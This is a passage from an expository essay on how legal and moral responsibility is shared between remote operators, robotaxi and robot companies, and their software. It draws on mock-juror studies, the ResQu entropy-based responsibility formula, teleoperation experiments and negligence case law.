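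*Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) describes a very small experiment in which some participants met a robot that appeared to have two controllers, Ping and Pong. When each seemed to control a separate part of the robot, eight of 12 participants blamed Pong for its mistakes in a sorting task. When the two controllers seemed to share control, eight of 12 blamed both. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant in a second task. In a third group, whose robot had only Ping, all 12 blamed Ping. Similarly, a guest who does not know that a home robot has a remote operator can blame only the robot, its owner or its maker.

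None of these experiments seems to have included a remote driver or remote assistant. A useful next experiment would keep the accident the same and vary only whether the person sat in the car, steered it from another city or clicked "No" on a screen.

### Mock jurors and the software's share

The experiment most like a trial concerns generative AI rather than vehicles. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, including a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system itself. Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 assigned some fault to the AI system.

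The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had begun with the same percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
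| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A gave the software's whole share to the company. B divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. C moved all of it, and some of the company's own share, to the victim and the user. Compensation is usually reduced by the victim's share, so a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's.

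In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its fault moved to the victim or the user. If proportional increases like B's do not count as a shift, the number falls to 26 of 95. Nguyen and colleagues point out that American courts often use the proportional method when one wrongdoer is bankrupt. But a bankrupt stranger is a poor comparison for software that the company chose and runs, so the higher count is more relevant to robotaxis and home robots.

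A judge could reduce the problem by giving the jury a verdict form with a single line for the company, covering both its software and its employees. Some courts already combine the shares of employer and employee. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 45% to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two shares, which put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for owing the full sum. If a robotaxi company employs its remote staff, the same approach would make the division between worker and software irrelevant to the victim. The division would still matter if a contractor employed the staff, or if a prosecutor was considering charges against the worker.

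Courts and legislators can use these experiments to anticipate likely biases and to word jury instructions. The experiments can't show what a particular worker deserves, because a majority of participants can judge unfairly. The researchers also fix the facts in advance. Awad and Levine's participants knew that both drivers had erred, whereas in a real case the parties may spend months arguing about whether they had. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together, which could weaken or strengthen a bias.

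### A formula for the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure a person's actual effect on the outcome rather than opinion. They distinguish this effect from the person's role, meaning the duties the person has on paper. Their formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

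Human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation sensed, concluded and proposed. *H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known, and the model attributes all of it to the human.

Suppose a vehicle's software proposes "go" half the time and "stop" half the time, and a remote operator reverses a random 2% of its proposals. "Go" and "stop" are still equally common outcomes, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the proposal will predict the outcome correctly 98% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is:

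−(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) = 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bit

The human share is therefore 14%. It is larger than the 2% reversal rate because each rare reversal carries a lot of information. If the operator reverses 20% of proposals, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bit and the share is 72%. At 50%, the proposal gives no information about the outcome, and the share is 100%.

### Why influence is not fault

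An operator who reverses 20% of proposals for no reason is dangerous. Another operator might reverse 20% because the software was wrong in exactly those cases. If the software's errors are spread evenly between "go" and "stop", both operators score 72%.

An operator who approves everything the software proposes scores zero for responsibility, whether they checked each proposal and found it correct or were asleep. If a sleeping operator lets the software drive into a pedestrian, a prosecutor will care that the operator was asleep, but the formula does not measure that. An operator who reverses every proposal also scores zero, because the outcome is still perfectly predictable from the software's proposal.

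The result also depends on which decisions are counted. Suppose a car makes 99% of its go-or-stop decisions alone and asks a remote assistant about the other 1%, always following the answer. Suppose also that "go" and "stop" are equally common in both groups, and that nothing in the car's data predicts the assistant's answers. The assistant's share is then 1% if all decisions are counted, but 100% if only those the car asked about are counted. After a crash, a company could cite the first figure to argue that its software drives, or the second to blame the assistant.

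The formula also gives an average over many events and assumes that the system's behaviour does not change over time, whereas a court judges one event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore developed three retrospective measures, two of which apply to a single past interaction. Like the formula, these measure causal influence, so a court could not learn from them whether the person had been careless.

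The original measure is more useful for showing when human control exists only in name. In 2018, Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon that classifies targets while a person makes the final decision. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share of responsibility fell below 20%. When the machine was three times as good, the share was close to zero, although the operator could still overrule it every time. Douer and Meyer warn that calling such operators responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability.

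A regulator could run the same calculation on control-room records. If remote staff approve 9,980 of every 10,000 proposals, and "go" and "stop" are equally common, their measured share of responsibility is about 2%. A share that low could mean that the software is excellent or that the staff approve without looking. To tell which, the regulator would have to send the staff some deliberately wrong proposals.

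Douer and Meyer also tested their model's predictions on people in two laboratory experiments, described in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Participants sorted items into two categories with help from classification systems of varying quality. The predictions correlated strongly with both participants' actual share of responsibility and the share they felt they had. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had an excellent system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so had a larger share of responsibility than the model predicted.

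This matters for remote operation because an operator who wants to be useful may overrule the software when it is right. But a laboratory classification task differs from a control room, where the software alerts an operator precisely because it may be wrong.

### What remote operators can do

Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays. Driving was already worse at about 300 milliseconds. Two of the robotaxi companies that answered Senator Markey reported similar delays, though neither says its staff drive the cars.

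Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, removed delay from their simulation to compare three ways of guiding a car past motorway roadworks. The 23 participants could draw a path by dragging the mouse, place points for the software to connect, or choose one of several paths the software offered. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with them all, or 30 seconds per car when there were four.

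Participants preferred choosing from the software's paths and rated that method the most usable, though it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing paths by hand. This may be partly because drawing took more work. At the default zoom, a car needed at least ten drawn paths to clear the roadworks, compared with seven sets of points or three choices. Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse.

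The preferred method also gives the operator less influence because the software has already narrowed the options. In the experiment, the car followed the chosen path without checking that it led out of the roadworks, so the operator was responsible for the plan. A company using this method should let operators reject every option, or it will be holding them responsible for a choice the software made.

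Colley and colleagues also cite research by Cummings and others, who consider it unsafe to expect a remote driver to take over within seconds at high speed. This would limit remote takeovers to cars that have stopped or are travelling below about 10 mph. A company that relies on takeovers at higher speeds is asking its staff to do something they cannot reliably do.

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes while they watched six video feeds from two robots. Participants then replayed moments when their gaze had shifted and explained why. Some gaze patterns were common to the group, but others varied by person and scenario. The researchers want designers to use this information so that a robot doing something harmless does not distract the operator from one doing something risky.

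Lawyers might want the same data after an accident. A record of an operator looking at a phone for ten minutes would be strong evidence, but two seconds of looking at the wrong robot would be much weaker evidence because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, eye tracking alone can't determine why someone's gaze moved. If the other robot had just made a sudden, meaningless movement, its designers might be more at fault than the operator.

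### How much care to expect

Alabama law makes the remote driver of a commercial vehicle its legal operator. According to Gallun, the lawyer whom Yoshida interviewed, ordinary negligence applies as it would to a driver in the cab, and drink-driving laws and duties to report accidents may apply too. Drink-driving laws are easy to apply to remote drivers. The other rules may be harder to apply, because a remote driver may be unable to hear a shout, feel a bump or turn to look, as a driver in the cab can.

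Driving remotely doesn't excuse every mistake. A remote driver should slow down or stop when the picture is poor or late, just as a careful driver slows down in fog. It is therefore fair to require remote drivers to stay sober and alert, keep to a speed at which they can stop given the delay, and refuse to continue when they can't see enough. It isn't fair to require them to see what no camera showed, react faster than the connection allows, or watch four cars as closely as one.

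A remote assistant's duty should cover the question they were asked and any danger that was obvious on the screen. They should look at all the material they receive and say so when it does not settle the question. This is reasonable only if the screen offers "can't tell" as an answer and the company does not penalise people for choosing it.

An expert could test whether an assistant met this standard by showing the same pictures to 20 other trained assistants under the same time limit, mixed in with ordinary requests so that nobody knows which one led to an accident. If 12 of them give the same wrong answer, the picture or the prompt probably caused the mistake, and the claim should be against the company. If only one does, that is some evidence of carelessness, but it is not conclusive, because careful people also make mistakes. An assistant who is right 99.5% of the time and answers 400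 requests in a shift will still get about two wrong.

The objection to judging workers by their equipment is that victims may lose a simple claim. The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), where a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The court held her to the standard of a competent driver, even though she was doing her best, partly because insurance would pay.

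The same reasoning supports a strict civil standard for remote driving, provided that the employer or its insurer pays and cannot recover the money from the worker. A court could ask whether a careful driver in the vehicle would have avoided the crash, so that the company pays for crashes caused by the limits of its cameras and connection. Before punishing the worker, the court should instead ask what a competent person could have done with the worker's screen in the time available.
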